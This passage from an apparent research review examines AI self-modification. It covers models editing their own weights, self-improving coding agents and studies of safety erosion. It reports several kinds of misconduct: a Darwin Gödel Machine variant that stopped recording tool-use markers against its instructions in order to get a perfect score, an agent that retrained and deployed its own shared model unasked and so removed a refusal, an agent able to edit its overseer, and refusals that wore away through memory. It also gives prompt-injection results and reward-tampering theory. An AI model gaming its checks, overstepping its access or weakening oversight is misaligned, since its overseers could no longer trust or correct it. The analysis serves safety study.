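| 5 | Raised a forgetting rate in layer 62 | Withdrew after the check | No evaluation |
| 6 | Lowered a forgetting rate in nine layers | Withdrew after the check | No evaluation |
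| 8 | Raised the timing setting by 0.5 in all 48 linear-attention layers | Submitted | +6.6 points |

Six of the eight sessions ended without a significant gain, and two sessions under an earlier version of the procedure produced no submission. Still, the best edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8%, a gain that is unlikely to be due to chance (95% interval 5.0 to 8.1 points).

The edit was surprisingly crude, raising the timing setting in the same way in every linear-attention layer. These layers keep a running summary of the text and gradually forget the older parts. In the model's own account, raising the setting makes them forget faster, so long reasoning gets stuck less often. By contrast, the edit that weakened a carefully measured direction in layer 8 gained only 1.1 points.

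With the edit from session 8, the share of answers that hit the token limit fell from 33.6% to 26.1%. This 7.5-point drop is about as large as the rise in accuracy, so the edit probably helped mainly by letting the model finish problems it could already solve, rather than by improving its mathematics. The gain in accuracy might be smaller with a higher token limit.

Fan and colleagues also plot the accuracy of "the model in use", which rises across sessions and never falls. Every session started from the base weights, and each submitted edit replaced the one before, so the edits did not accumulate. The steady rise therefore depends partly on the order of the sessions. If the edit from session 8 had come first, submitting the edit from session 2 would have lowered accuracy from 63.8% to 61.3%.

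The smaller models did much worse. About nine in ten of the 2-billion-weight model's code runs failed, and it described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights" that it could edit. The 4-billion-weight model ran 17 paired tests, and its edited version solved nothing in any of them. It kept adding edits anyway and withdrew them all only at the end.

The 9-billion-weight model submitted an edit that ruined it. It had mostly added random noise to weights in its last layers, and it tested the result only on problems it was already failing, which couldn't reveal a loss of accuracy. It concluded that its changes had made things worse or had no effect, but submitted them anyway. On 200 unseen problems, its accuracy fell from 47.5% to 0%, and every answer was garbled text that ran to the token limit. The check on reserved problems, which was added after this model's session,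 would surely have caught the fault. If the retailer's agent did the same to the shared checkpoint, the customer-service bot and the agent would both stop working, and the engineer would need a backup.

Fan and colleagues say the ability to rewrite oneself emerges with scale. The ordering of the four model sizes fits that claim, and so does how they failed, since only the largest model consistently acted on the results of its own tests. But the comparison covers only one model family, and each size had only one or two sessions working on its own weights, so it can't show where the threshold lies or how sharp it is.

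People also chose the goal, advised the model to start with its wrong and unfinished answers, and supplied a ready-made function for weakening a direction. The experiment shows that a fairly small open model can make itself better at something when asked and equipped to do so. It gives no evidence about whether a model would start such a project unprompted.

The most important finding for anyone who gives agents tools may be how little computing the edits require. Each session behind the largest gains took a few hours on one graphics processor and involved no training job, so a company couldn't prevent the edits by removing its fine-tuning tool or detect them by watching for large training runs. The agent needs write access to the weights and a way to run the edited version. An agent that reaches its model over the internet, through another company's service, normally has neither.

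### Repairing a damaged copy

An edit may fail to help because the editor is at fault or because no change to the weights would solve the problem. Fan and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which they knew a solution existed. They overwrote eight rows of one matrix in layer 30 with random noise in a copy of the 27-billion-weight model. This altered about one weight in 190,000, but the copy solved none of the problems. They told the model only that some values in a copy of its weights had been corrupted.

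The model first tested edits to the earliest layers, which didn't work. It then compared the largest number in each output matrix with the median. The largest was 1,397 times the median in the damaged matrix and at most 162 times the median in the others. The model wrote a rule that capped every value at 15 times the median, and applied it to the damaged matrix and 19 others. The repaired copy solved 33.0% of 200 unseen problems, while the undamaged model solved 58.5%.

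The model diagnosed the fault better than it repaired it. When Fan and colleagues applied the rule only to the matrix the model had named, accuracy reached 55.0%, so the other 19 changes did considerable harm. The model had never worked with images in the session, but its repair also raised accuracy on six sets of image problems from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the undamaged model. Evidently it had fixed the fault rather than just tuned the copy to the practice problems.

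However, the fault was easy to find. Fan and colleagues used noise at 200 times the matrix's normal spread, because noise at 20 or 60 times barely affected accuracy on a set of easy problems. Damage that large stands out in a simple statistic. Three smaller models all failed at the equivalent task, though in one the damaged matrix had about eight times the spread of any other matrix, and the model printed that figure without commenting on it.

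The name "self-repair" also slightly overstates the result, because the model doing the work ran on undamaged weights and repaired a damaged copy of itself. The copy's answers were mostly loops and broken text, so it could hardly have run the session. This limits what the result implies for people who deliberately change a model's weights, for instance to remove a dangerous ability. A model might in principle undo such a change, but it would have to find a much subtler alteration, and an altered model would have only its remaining abilities to work with.

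### When the edited model makes the next edit

None of the eight mathematics sessions built on an earlier one. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), by most of the same researchers, let the edits carry forward. The 27-billion-weight model acted in a text simulation of a household, where it was given tasks such as cooling a mug and putting it in a cabinet. "Embodied" here means that the model acts in an environment, and there was no robot. Between stretches of work, during periods the paper calls nights, the model examined its record and could edit its weights. Each night began with the weights left by the previous one.

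The model kept only one edit in four nights, which it made on the second night. It had noticed that many of its replies reached the 512-token limit before naming any action, which wasted the step, so it changed one matrix in layer 16 to make this less common. On tasks it had never seen, the edited agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, compared with 41.6% for the original, and the share of wasted steps fell from 45.9% to 39.5%. The model started from the edited weights on the third and fourth nights but made no further gains. On the fourth, an edit did well in the model's own tests but not on reserved tasks, and the model withdrew it. The paper calls this "multi-round, stable, continual self-improvement". The first edit did last through two more nights, but one success followed by two failures is little evidence of continuing improvement.

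Zhang and Li had Qwen3.8-27B edit its own weights for five generations. In each generation, eight independent sessions each proposed one edit. Software compared the candidates with the current model on 500 hidden problems, using four answers per problem, and merged the best candidate if it improved the score at all. The edited model then proposed the next round of edits.

Accuracy on the hidden problems rose from 73.95% to 76.45% over four generations, with gains of 1.20, 0.50, 0.10 and 0.70 points. The fifth generation brought no improvement. These gains are small, and 0.10 points is just two more correct answers out of 2,000. The same 500 problems were also used to choose the best of eight candidates each time, which favours candidates that score well by chance. On a separate test set not used for that choice, accuracy rose from 76.30% to 77.75%, or 29 more correct answers out of 2,000.

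Much larger gains appeared in a much weaker model. Ling and colleagues took the 0.8-billion-weight model that GPT-6 Astra had edited and had it edit itself. The model saw a list of its 318 weight tables, picked one or two, received statistics about them and proposed a change. The researchers' program tested the change on practice questions and kept it if the score improved. The best results were a rise from 11.8% to 62.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 7.0% to 32.2% on MATH500. One successful version differed from the original in only 16 numbers.

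Those were the best of many runs. In runs that Ling and colleagues had chosen before the search began, gains averaged 24.7 points on GSM8K and 7.7 on MATH500. These gains are still large, but the original model had a lot of room to improve.

The model showed little sign of understanding what it was doing. Of its 11,580 proposals, 69% were invalid, mostly because they repeated an earlier edit or broke an explicit rule. When the tables were listed in layer order, 62% of valid edits were in the first layer listed. The model's explanation for one of its most successful edits was that it was undoing an accidental multiplication by −1.9795, but the edit multiplied by almost the same number again. Its whole explanation for another edit was "The cost of one chair is $11."

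Ling and colleagues therefore replaced the editor with a program that made random changes. In one of their two set-ups, the best random result on GSM8K was 32.8%, against 31.9% for self-editing. Self-editing did better on MATH500, where the best self-edited model reached 17.3% and random search with the same budget found no improvement. So the model's choice of edits helped on the harder problems, but much of the improvement came from trying many changes and keeping the ones that worked.

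They also tested whether the edits made the model a better editor, which recursive self-improvement requires. They let the solver change as before but had the original, unedited model write every proposal. On average, this frozen editor did about as well as one that received its own edits, so the edited model had become better at mathematics but not noticeably better at editing. The model was very small, so the result may not hold for stronger ones. Of the two studies that let larger models build on their own edits, one stopped after four nights and the other after five generations, too soon to settle whether gains could build up over a long run.

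Most of the gains that these studies explain came from reducing one fault, the model's failure to finish its answers. GPT-6 Astra's target model got stuck in loops while reasoning, and the 27-billion-weight model that Fan and colleagues used ran out of tokens both on mathematics problems and in the simulated household. This fault is unusually well suited to weight editing because it is easy to measure, it keeps the model from using abilities it already has, and a small change can reduce it. Models that their developers have trained more carefully may have fewer such faults.

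### An agent that retrained itself while fixing an application

In each of these experiments, researchers told a model to change weights, either its own or another model's. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, which Irregular published in September 2026, describes an experiment with no such instruction. The setup was much like the retailer's. A coding agent and an application it maintained both loaded the same checkpoint of an open-weight model, which ran on the organisation's own machines.

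The application translated plain requests into "kelp", a query language that Irregular had invented. For example, a request to add a column containing each rating minus 1.09 should produce:

`kelp.alter(table='rows').derive(rating_new=rating - 1.09)`

The language was fictional, so the model couldn't have learned it beforehand, and the application scored 0% at the start. Irregular told the agent that users were getting incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. The instruction didn't mention training, weights or deployment. The agent had access to the application's code, tools for testing it, training software and the model's weights, and it could deploy a new model.

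The agent traced the wrong outputs to the shared model, trained it further and deployed the new version. This replaced the model behind both the application and every future instance of the agent.

Agents didn't always do this. They were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to training tools and the weights, and less likely when Irregular provided a clear way to fix the application itself. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested training, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update. Irregular's executive summary describes these effects without giving rates.

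Irregular sells security work, so it has a commercial interest in such risks. It also built the environment so that the agent could make this choice. Many companies would not give a coding agent the combination of training software, write access to the weights and the power to deploy a model. The result shows what an agent may do with that access, but it is weak evidence of how often agents have it.

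Within those limits, the experiment is the most direct evidence so far for the early part of the chain. Someone granted an agent tools for a maintenance job, the tools could change the agent's own model, the agent used them to do so, and the change outlasted the task. The agent didn't need to want to improve itself, because it happened to share a model with the system it was repairing. Fine-tuning is a standard way to make a model handle a new format, and the agents preferred an easy fix in the application when they had one, which looks like ordinary engineering judgement.

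Irregular also demonstrated two side effects. The retrained model could reproduce sensitive information from its training data without access to the original source. If the retailer's agent trained on real conversations, the bot or the coding agent might reveal customers' names and order details long after someone had deleted the original files. In the other demonstration, the agent's training removed a refusal the model had learned. Each change affected every service and agent that ran on the shared model.

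The lost refusal belongs to the fifth step of the chain, in which a change widens what the system can do. The model would now do something it had previously declined to do, even though it had gained no new permission. Irregular showed that this can happen but did not establish how often. It recommends separate checks on whether an agent may modify a model and on the model that results. The engineer could undo both side effects by restoring the old checkpoint, but she would first have to notice them, and if she tested the new model only on refund questions, she would see only that the bot had improved.

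## Tools for changing an agent's code, memory and toolset

An agent that can't change its own weights may still be able to change much of its behavior. Its instructions, saved notes and tool code are usually ordinary files, and a coding agent needs a file editor to do its work. If the editor can open those files, the agent has self-access without any training software.

### What a file editor can reach

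Suppose the retailer's engineer takes back the fine-tuning tool and leaves the agent a file editor and a way to run commands. The agent could add a line to its prompt telling it to read the refund policy before it changes anything. It could write a script that looks up an order and add it to its list of tools, or save a note about which fix worked last time. None of this would change the weights, but the agent would behave differently as soon as the scaffold loaded the new files.

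Both the agent's work and much of the agent itself are code, which makes it easy to confuse a change to one with a change to the other. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey, write *A*ₜ for the agent's configuration after *t* rounds of change. An update procedure uses the record of a task to propose a new version, *Ã*ₜ₊₁, and then:

*A*ₜ₊₁ = *Ã*ₜ₊₁ if the proposal is accepted, and *A*ₜ otherwise

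If the agent fixes a bug on the refund page, it changes the retailer's software but leaves *A*ₜ unchanged. If it also saves a rule for handling such bugs and later reads that rule, it has changed itself.

Some agents adopt changes to themselves immediately. Ren and colleagues describe Live-SWE-agent, which extends its own scaffold while working on a task. Delaying a change allows more testing, and the best-known experiments test every new version before building on it.

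### A coding agent that works on itself

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, built a system called SICA. Its first version could open, close and overwrite files, run commands and use a calculator. It could also hand parts of a job to sub-agents. Most of it ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights stayed fixed. Each round had four steps:

1. The software ran the newest version on several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring.
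2. It picked the best version so far.
3. That version read through the archive of earlier versions and results, chose an improvement and wrote it into the code.
4. The result became the newest version, and the next round began.

A version that did badly stayed in the archive as a record, but SICA didn't use it to make the next change. "Best" meant the highest value of

*U* = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, cost/$10)) + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, time/300 s))

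and the software halved *U* if the agent ran out of time. This formula has an odd consequence. An agent that gives up at once, at almost no cost, gets close to 0.5 for that problem, while one that solves it but uses the full five minutes and $10 gets 0.25. What a self-improving agent turns into depends a good deal on details like this.

SICA's success rate on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects, rose from 17% to 53%. The rise was uneven, with scores of 47% in round 9, 27% in round 13, 53% in round 14 and 51% in round 15, the last. With only 50 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about seven points, so differences between neighbouring rounds may mean little, but the overall rise is too large to be luck. The run cost about $7,000.

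Many of the improvements were mundane. The first version could change a file only by rewriting all of it, so the agent built itself a tool for editing selected lines. Later it added one for finding where a program defines a given name. Some of the gain came just from speed, because the five-minute limit had cut off slow early versions, as Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge. On hard mathematics and science questions the agent barely improved. One of its sub-agents ran on o3-mini, which already did well on such questions, and the main agent often just passed them to it. A better scaffold helps most when the model has trouble handling files and tools, and the frozen weights limit how much it can help.

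SICA also had an overseer, a separate model process that checked every 30 seconds whether the agent was stuck or had strayed from its task, and could cancel its work. The agent could edit the overseer's code. Such an overseer can still catch an agent that is stuck in a loop, but it would be a poor safeguard against one with a reason to weaken it.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Gödel machine, an older theoretical proposal by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, is a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for a practical AI agent. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test and, borrowing from evolution, kept a varied population of agents.

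The system began with one coding agent that had a command line and a file editor. In each round it selected a parent from its archive, favouring versions that scored well and had few offspring. The parent's failures on earlier tasks led to a proposal for one new feature, and the parent wrote that feature into its own code to make a child. The child then attempted ten tasks, and more if it did well. The system discarded a child only if it didn't run or could no longer edit code.

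A child agent that scored worse than its parent could still have descendants, whereas SICA always went back to its best version. In the lineage that produced the best agent for SWE-bench, the score twice fell below the parent's before rising past all earlier versions. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always built on the latest working version, one bad change made later progress harder.

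After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improved agent could view and replace parts of files, and could make several attempts at a task and use another model call to choose among them. The improvements carried over to another model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the model used during the search, the original agent scored 19.0% and the improved one 59.5%. Letting improved versions make the changes also helped, since gains tapered off quickly when the original agent made them all.

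*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent compare its attempts at several tasks, or compare its own attempt with that of an agent from another branch of the family tree, before deciding what to change. This raised the Polyglot score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, from 50.8% to 93.3% without changing its weights. The 2025 figures therefore understate what scaffold changes alone can do.

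### A variant that defeated its own test

Zhang and colleagues also tried using the Darwin Gödel Machine to prevent invented tool calls. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without calling anything, so it might report that all the tests had passed when none had run. The researchers scored each version of the agent on how well it prevented this, with a maximum score of 2. Their check relied on markers that the agent's own code recorded whenever it actually used a tool.

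One version scored 1.67 honestly, partly by removing invented results from the output. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two changes, but it hadn't solved the problem. It had stopped recording the markers, which its instructions said to leave alone, and the check found nothing wrong without them. This is a small case of *reward tampering*, in which a system changes the process that scores its behaviour instead of doing what the score was meant to measure.

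The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agent, and found such cases were more common when they left it visible. The archive held every change to the code, so they could see what had happened. But the scoring software ranked this version above the honest one, and the system favours high scorers when it selects parents. This can happen when one of many edits breaks the measure that the system selects by, even if the agent doesn't want to cheat.

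### Editing the procedure that makes the edits

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the step that turns failures into a proposal for the next change. They designed it for coding, and the agent couldn't alter it. An agent that gets better at programming will probably get better at editing its own program, but one that gets better at judging research papers may not. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines the part that does the task and the part that makes changes into one program, and lets the agent edit all of it. In the main experiments, the agent couldn't change how parents were selected or how scoring worked.

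On Polyglot, the new system did about as well as the old one, with its score rising from 8.4% to 26.7%. It also improved at two tasks outside coding. In predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper, its accuracy on unseen papers rose from zero to 71%, compared with 63% for an existing hand-built reviewer. The starting agent scored zero only because it gave its answers in the wrong format. In designing the reward used to train a simulated four-legged robot, its score rose from 0.060 to 0.372. When the researchers froze the part of the system that makes changes, typical scores were zero for predicting acceptance and 0.213 for designing the reward.

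One experiment tested whether the agents had learned anything general about improving agents. Zhang and colleagues took the change-making parts from these runs, froze them, and gave each 50 attempts to produce a grader for solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The original change-making part typically made no progress. With whole agents carried over from the earlier runs, the best grader typically reached 63%. Carrying over only the change-making part gave 62%, and carrying over only the part that does the task gave 10%.

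The carried-over agents had built themselves a record of how each version had scored and a memory for lessons. According to one entry, an early version had judged papers too harshly, and a later correction had made the judging too lenient.

These results also started from zero because of the format problem, so they exaggerate the gain. A test that started from a competent existing grader is a better guide. After 200 rounds, the grader's accuracy on the full benchmark had risen from 56.1% to 60.1%. When the original agent could edit its own change-making part for 200 rounds, it reached 61%, compared with 64% for the agents with earlier experience, a difference that could be due to chance. An editable improvement procedure evidently works, but earlier experience didn't clearly lead to a better final result.

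This would make review harder for the retailer. An engineer can read a new tool and decide whether it is safe. But if the agent has also rewritten how it chooses and checks its next tool, she has to judge changes that the agent hasn't made yet.

### When self-improvement wears away caution

All these systems select for a score, and the score usually measures how well the agent does its tasks. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, investigated what happens to the rest of an agent's behaviour. They define *misevolution* as self-evolution that deviates in unintended ways and leads to undesirable or harmful outcomes. Their general rule for a self-evolving agent is

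*θ*′ = *f*(*θ*, *τ*, *r*), with *θ* = (*M*, *mem*, *T*, *W*)

In this rule, *θ* stands for everything about the agent that can change, not only its weights. *M* is the model, *mem* is the memory, *T* is the set of tools, and *W* is the workflow, meaning the arrangement of the agent's steps. *τ* is the record of what the agent did on a task, and *r* is the feedback it received. The function *f* turns these into the next version of the agent, *θ*′, which then attempts the next task.

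In the retailer's case, *τ* might be a conversation that ended with a refund, *r* might be the customer's five-star rating, and the change might be a note in memory that refunds please customers. Designers choose *f* to improve performance, so the rule doesn't preserve the agent's caution unless the feedback also reflects it.

**Model.** Shao and colleagues tested the safety of models before and after training on tasks the models had created. Every model trained on data it had generated became less safe on the tests, even when that data contained nothing explicitly harmful. The safety of two Qwen2.5 models fell gradually over 200 training steps. A computer-use agent trained on tasks chosen to target its own failures stopped refusing some harmful instructions and stopped avoiding phishing sites. The researchers tried further safety training on one model, but it repaired little of the damage,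 raising the rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%.

**Memory.** A coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, spent three rounds fixing software and summarising what had worked. The researchers then gave it harmful coding requests, with those summaries in its input. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% without the summaries to 54.4% with them, and the share of requests for which it produced successful harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The model's weights did not change, so deleting the summaries would undo the effect. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision raised the refusal rate only to 66.9%.

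Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 short cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each, the agent's memory suggested that some shortcut had earned good feedback. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took an action that served the rating instead of the user or the company. Without the memories, no model did so. The researchers wrote the memories to be tempting, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often real memories would mislead an agent.

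A longer simulation came closer to that, with an agent based on Qwen2.5-72B handling 100 rounds of customer service. The agent behaved stably until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60, it had adopted the rule that refunds bring good ratings, and its safety collapsed. This could easily happen to the retailer's bot. The engineer might remove the false refund promises from the weights and later find that the bot had learned them again from its reviews.

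In 25 cases, an agent first got a harmless task for which it might build a tool, then a similar task in which a careless tool could do damage. For example, a tool that unpacks an archive without checking the file paths inside it is harmless until someone supplies an archive designed to overwrite system files. Across eight models, the second task ended unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. The paper's introduction gives a figure of over 76%, which is the result for the worst model, GPT-4o. Some of the unsafe outcomes came from faulty tools, and others from the agent using a sound tool without the necessary checks.

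The researchers also hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, producing 371 samples, and asked agents to turn them into tools. The most careful of six models, Qwen3-235B, refused 7.3% of the samples, and GPT-4o refused 0.27%. Much of the problem was that the agents didn't check the code. When instructed to assess the project's safety first, Qwen3-235B refused 69%.

**Workflow.** A program searched for the best arrangement of steps for a coding agent, again using Qwen2.5-72B. The winning arrangement looks harmless. It makes three independent attempts, and a final step picks the best. But refusals of harmful coding requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, because the final step tended to pick the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was often the most harmful one.

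### Newer models

A later test included 11 newer models. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, repeated the memory and tool tests. Some of the same researchers worked on both studies, so this isn't an independent check. Five of the models show the range:

| Model | Unsafe in customer-service cases, without and with memory | Unsafe use of its own tools | Accepted malicious code | Accepted it after a safety reminder |
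|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0%, then 100% | 24% | 83.7% | 20.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0%, then 0% | 40% | 86.2% | 3.1% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0%, then 100% | 56% | 95.0% | 2.7% |
| Grok-4 | 0%, then 100% | 48% | 94.4% | 70.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0%, then 90% | 40% | 88.2% | 86.8% |

The customer-service column covers ten cases per model, and the tool column covers 25. These samples are small, but ten of the 11 models became unsafe in at least nine of the ten customer-service cases once they had a misleading memory. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted in every case in all four fields, so having a memory doesn't make the problem unavoidable.

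Reminders worked very well for some models faced with malicious code and hardly at all for others. They helped less in the memory tests. A reminder cut GPT-5.2's unsafe rate from 100% to zero in the sales cases but left it at 100% in customer service. The tests covered only models available by the end of January 2026, so the results may not apply to later ones.

### Agents that rewrote their own instructions on a forum

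In those tests, researchers supplied the memories or arranged the tasks. Liu and colleagues also let agents act freely for 48 hours on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that gives a model access to a computer's files, command line and browser. OpenClaw keeps an agent's core instructions in a text file called SOUL, which the agent can edit. The researchers used four open models and started them with SOUL files that instructed them to be trusting, moderately careful or strict about security.

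The agents stored what they learned in six places: their current context, new notes, log files, Python code, the SOUL file and files describing skills. Someone who wanted to know what an agent had learned would have to check all six.

Agents running on MiniMax-M2.1 often edited their SOUL files, while those on less capable models mostly read the posts and left their instructions alone. A strict starting file prevented most of the editing. Liu and colleagues suggest that agents below a certain level of capability don't absorb what they read, but four models are too few to establish such a threshold.

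All four models fell for fewer prompt injections with the SOUL file that a MiniMax-M2.1 agent had edited than with their original instructions, although the forum's unvetted text could have made the agents easier to fool. Prompt injections are instructions planted in material that an agent reads so that it will follow them. The researchers tested each model with both sets of instructions on 30 web pages containing such injections. The number of successful attacks fell from 16 to 10 for the weakest model, from 7 to 4 for DeepSeek-V3.2, from 11 to 10 for Qwen3-235B and from 1 to 0 for MiniMax-M2.1.

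The tested changes did no harm and probably helped. The agents likely picked up caution from the forum, which was unusually concerned with security; many of its most popular posts were about it. Agents might pick up something worse from another forum. MiniMax-M2.1, whose edits helped here, was unsafe in all ten customer-service cases when its memory favoured refunds. The experiment tested only one agent's edited file and none of the other five kinds of storage.

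### Are these just ordinary software faults?

A sceptic could say that few of these problems are unique to AI systems that change themselves. Human programmers also write insecure tools, install malicious packages and optimise for the wrong measure. A figure like 65.5% is hard to interpret unless we know how often people make the same mistakes on the same tasks. Software teams already have remedies, such as code review, security scans and backups.

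I think the objection is right about most of the individual faults. The unpacking tool has a well-known kind of bug that a standard scanner might catch. But two things change when an agent keeps its own modifications.

A bad answer affects one customer, but a bad note or tool persists and affects every later task that uses it. Zhou and colleagues point out that a change deeper in the agent can influence more decisions and is harder to trace or reverse. A note may also cause problems without containing an error that a scanner could find. The record that a refund earned five stars was accurate, but the agent drew a bad lesson from it.

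Self-improving agents can pass flaws on to later versions. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each child agent starts from its parent's code and then helps write the code of its own children. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) found that contaminated benchmarks could lead self-improving agents to later versions that wrote insecure code even on clean tasks. The flaw often survived further improvement on clean benchmarks.

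A longer line of changes is more likely to contain a flaw that the tests missed. Suppose each accepted change has a 1% chance of introducing such a flaw, and later changes never remove one. After 80 changes in a row, the chance of at least one flaw is 1 − 0.99⁸⁰, or about 55%. Human programmers also accumulate flaws, but they usually work more slowly, and someone other than the program being changed decides what to accept. In these experiments, that decision depended mostly on a test score, and one agent had already found a way to get a perfect score without doing the job.

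## Whether a system would choose to change itself or its reward

In most experiments, researchers either asked a model to change itself or put it in a loop that kept doing so. The agent that retrained its own model while repairing an application did so without being asked, but the change helped it finish the repair. An agent might also have a reason to change itself that is unrelated to its task. Theorists debated this possibility long before anyone could run such an agent, and the answer depends on how the agent judges its own future.

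### Why almost any goal would favour self-improvement

In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced goal-seeking systems will tend to study how they work and improve themselves, even if their goals are harmless. He called such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, uses the example of a robot that plays chess. If the robot finds a more efficient way to search for moves, that single change will improve its play in every later game. A robot that sells shoes or proves theorems would have the same reason to improve itself.

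The same reasoning gives the robot a reason to keep its goal as it is. Omohundro imagined an arsonist persuading a book-loving agent to adopt the goal of burning books. By the agent's present goal, that future is about as bad as possible, so the agent should avoid any change that might lead there. This makes self-modification very risky for the agent, as well as very valuable. Omohundro expected such systems to examine themselves closely and write down their goals explicitly before changing their own code.

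He also thought it was hopeless to rely on barriers against self-improvement. A capable system that couldn't reach its own code, or was averse to editing it, could build a second system to do the work.

Omohundro allowed three exceptions to the rule that agents preserve their goals. An agent might have a goal that refers to its own stored goal, for example that the stored goal should have the value zero. It might delete parts of a very large goal to save space. Or it might add a desire for revenge and show this to its rivals, because a rival who believes the threat is less likely to attack. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* also mentions an exception to the drive for self-improvement, an AI whose goal is to be as unintelligent as possible.

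### What the argument assumes about goals

Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that has a goal and takes the actions most likely to accomplish it. He defended this definition with the expected utility theorem from economics. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis would keep paying to travel in a circle and never end up better off. According to the theorem, an agent that avoids all losses of this kind must behave as if it gave every outcome a number, its *utility*, and chose the action with the highest average utility.

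But the theorem leaves open what the agent assigns utility to. A consistent agent could care only about finishing today's task, and it would then gain nothing from having a better search method next year. An agent would have a drive to improve itself only if its goal extended well beyond the present task and it could foresee how changing itself would affect its later work.

The improvement also has to make up for the time it takes. Suppose an agent has *n* steps left, produces 1 unit of output per step, and can spend one step on a change that raises its output by 10%. It should make the change only if 1.1 × (*n* − 1) is more than *n*, which requires more than 11 steps. The retailer's agent would gain nothing from this change with ten steps left before the bot was due back online, but it would gain a great deal if it expected to do the same job for years.

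It is unclear how well current language-model agents fit Omohundro's definition. An agent in a scaffold pursues tasks over many steps, and longer tasks give it more chances to benefit from improving itself. But its goal comes mostly from a prompt, and it usually stops when the task ends.

### Judging the future by the present goal

Omohundro noticed that his argument could fail if a system's goal was badly stated. For example, a chess robot whose goal is to maximize its counter of games won can increase the number without playing. Researchers call this *wireheading*, after experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains pressed a button for pleasure instead of eating. Omohundro's remedy was to state the goal in terms of what should happen in the world.

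Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into theorems. They imagined an agent that can replace its goal or its way of choosing actions at any step. Let *h*ₖ be everything that has happened up to step *k*, and let *u*ₖ be the agent's goal at step *k*, a function that gives each history a score from 0 to 1. The discount factor *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, makes later scores count for less. One kind of agent, which they call *hedonistic*, maximises the expected value of

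*u*ₜ₊₁(*h*ₜ) + *γu*ₜ₊₂(*h*ₜ₊₁) + *γ*²*u*ₜ₊₃(*h*ₜ₊₂) + …

This agent scores each future moment with whatever goal it will have by then, so it can switch to a goal that gives every history a score of 1. Its total then becomes 1 + *γ* + *γ*² + …, or 1/(1 − *γ*), the highest possible value (10 when *γ* = 0.9).

A *realistic* agent maximises the expected value of

*u*ₜ(*h*ₜ) + *γu*ₜ(*h*ₜ₊₁) + *γ*²*u*ₜ(*h*ₜ₊₂) + …

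Here the agent uses its present goal to score the whole future, and it correctly predicts that a changed version of itself would act differently. An *ignorant* agent also uses its present goal, but it predicts its future actions as if no change could affect them.

| Agent | Goal that scores the future | Whose future actions it predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have then | Either version's | Adopts a goal that is always satisfied |
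| Ignorant | Its present goal | Its present self's | Doesn't care whether it changes, so may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its present goal | Its changed self's | Makes only changes that are harmless by its present goal |

For example, a reinforcement learning agent that plays chess through a text interface might discover a bug that lets it overwrite its own goal. The hedonistic version gives itself a permanent perfect score. It then has no reason to play chess, and may act only to stop anyone from restoring the old goal. The realistic version foresees that it would stop trying to win if it changed its goal, so it does not change it.

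The result for realistic agents doesn't require designers to punish self-modification, and it holds even for an agent that can make any change to itself. However, Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows exactly what each change would do, and an agent that retrains its own weights doesn't know this. The result also covers only changes to the agent's goal. A realistic agent whose goal is a high reward could still alter the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened.

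### The choice in numbers

Suppose the retailer's agent has ten steps left and earns a reward of 1 for each step of honest work. It could instead use one step to rewrite the scoring program. It would then do no more useful work, but the program would report a reward of 5 for each of the nine remaining steps.

An agent that maximises the reward it will later receive tampers, because tampering yields a reward of 9 × 5 = 45 and working yields only 10. An agent that evaluates the future by its present goal counts the useful work that would get done, which is 0 if it tampers and 10 if it doesn't, so it keeps working. Both agents understand the scoring program equally well. More intelligence would help the reward-maximising agent find better ways to tamper, but it wouldn't give the other agent any reason to try.

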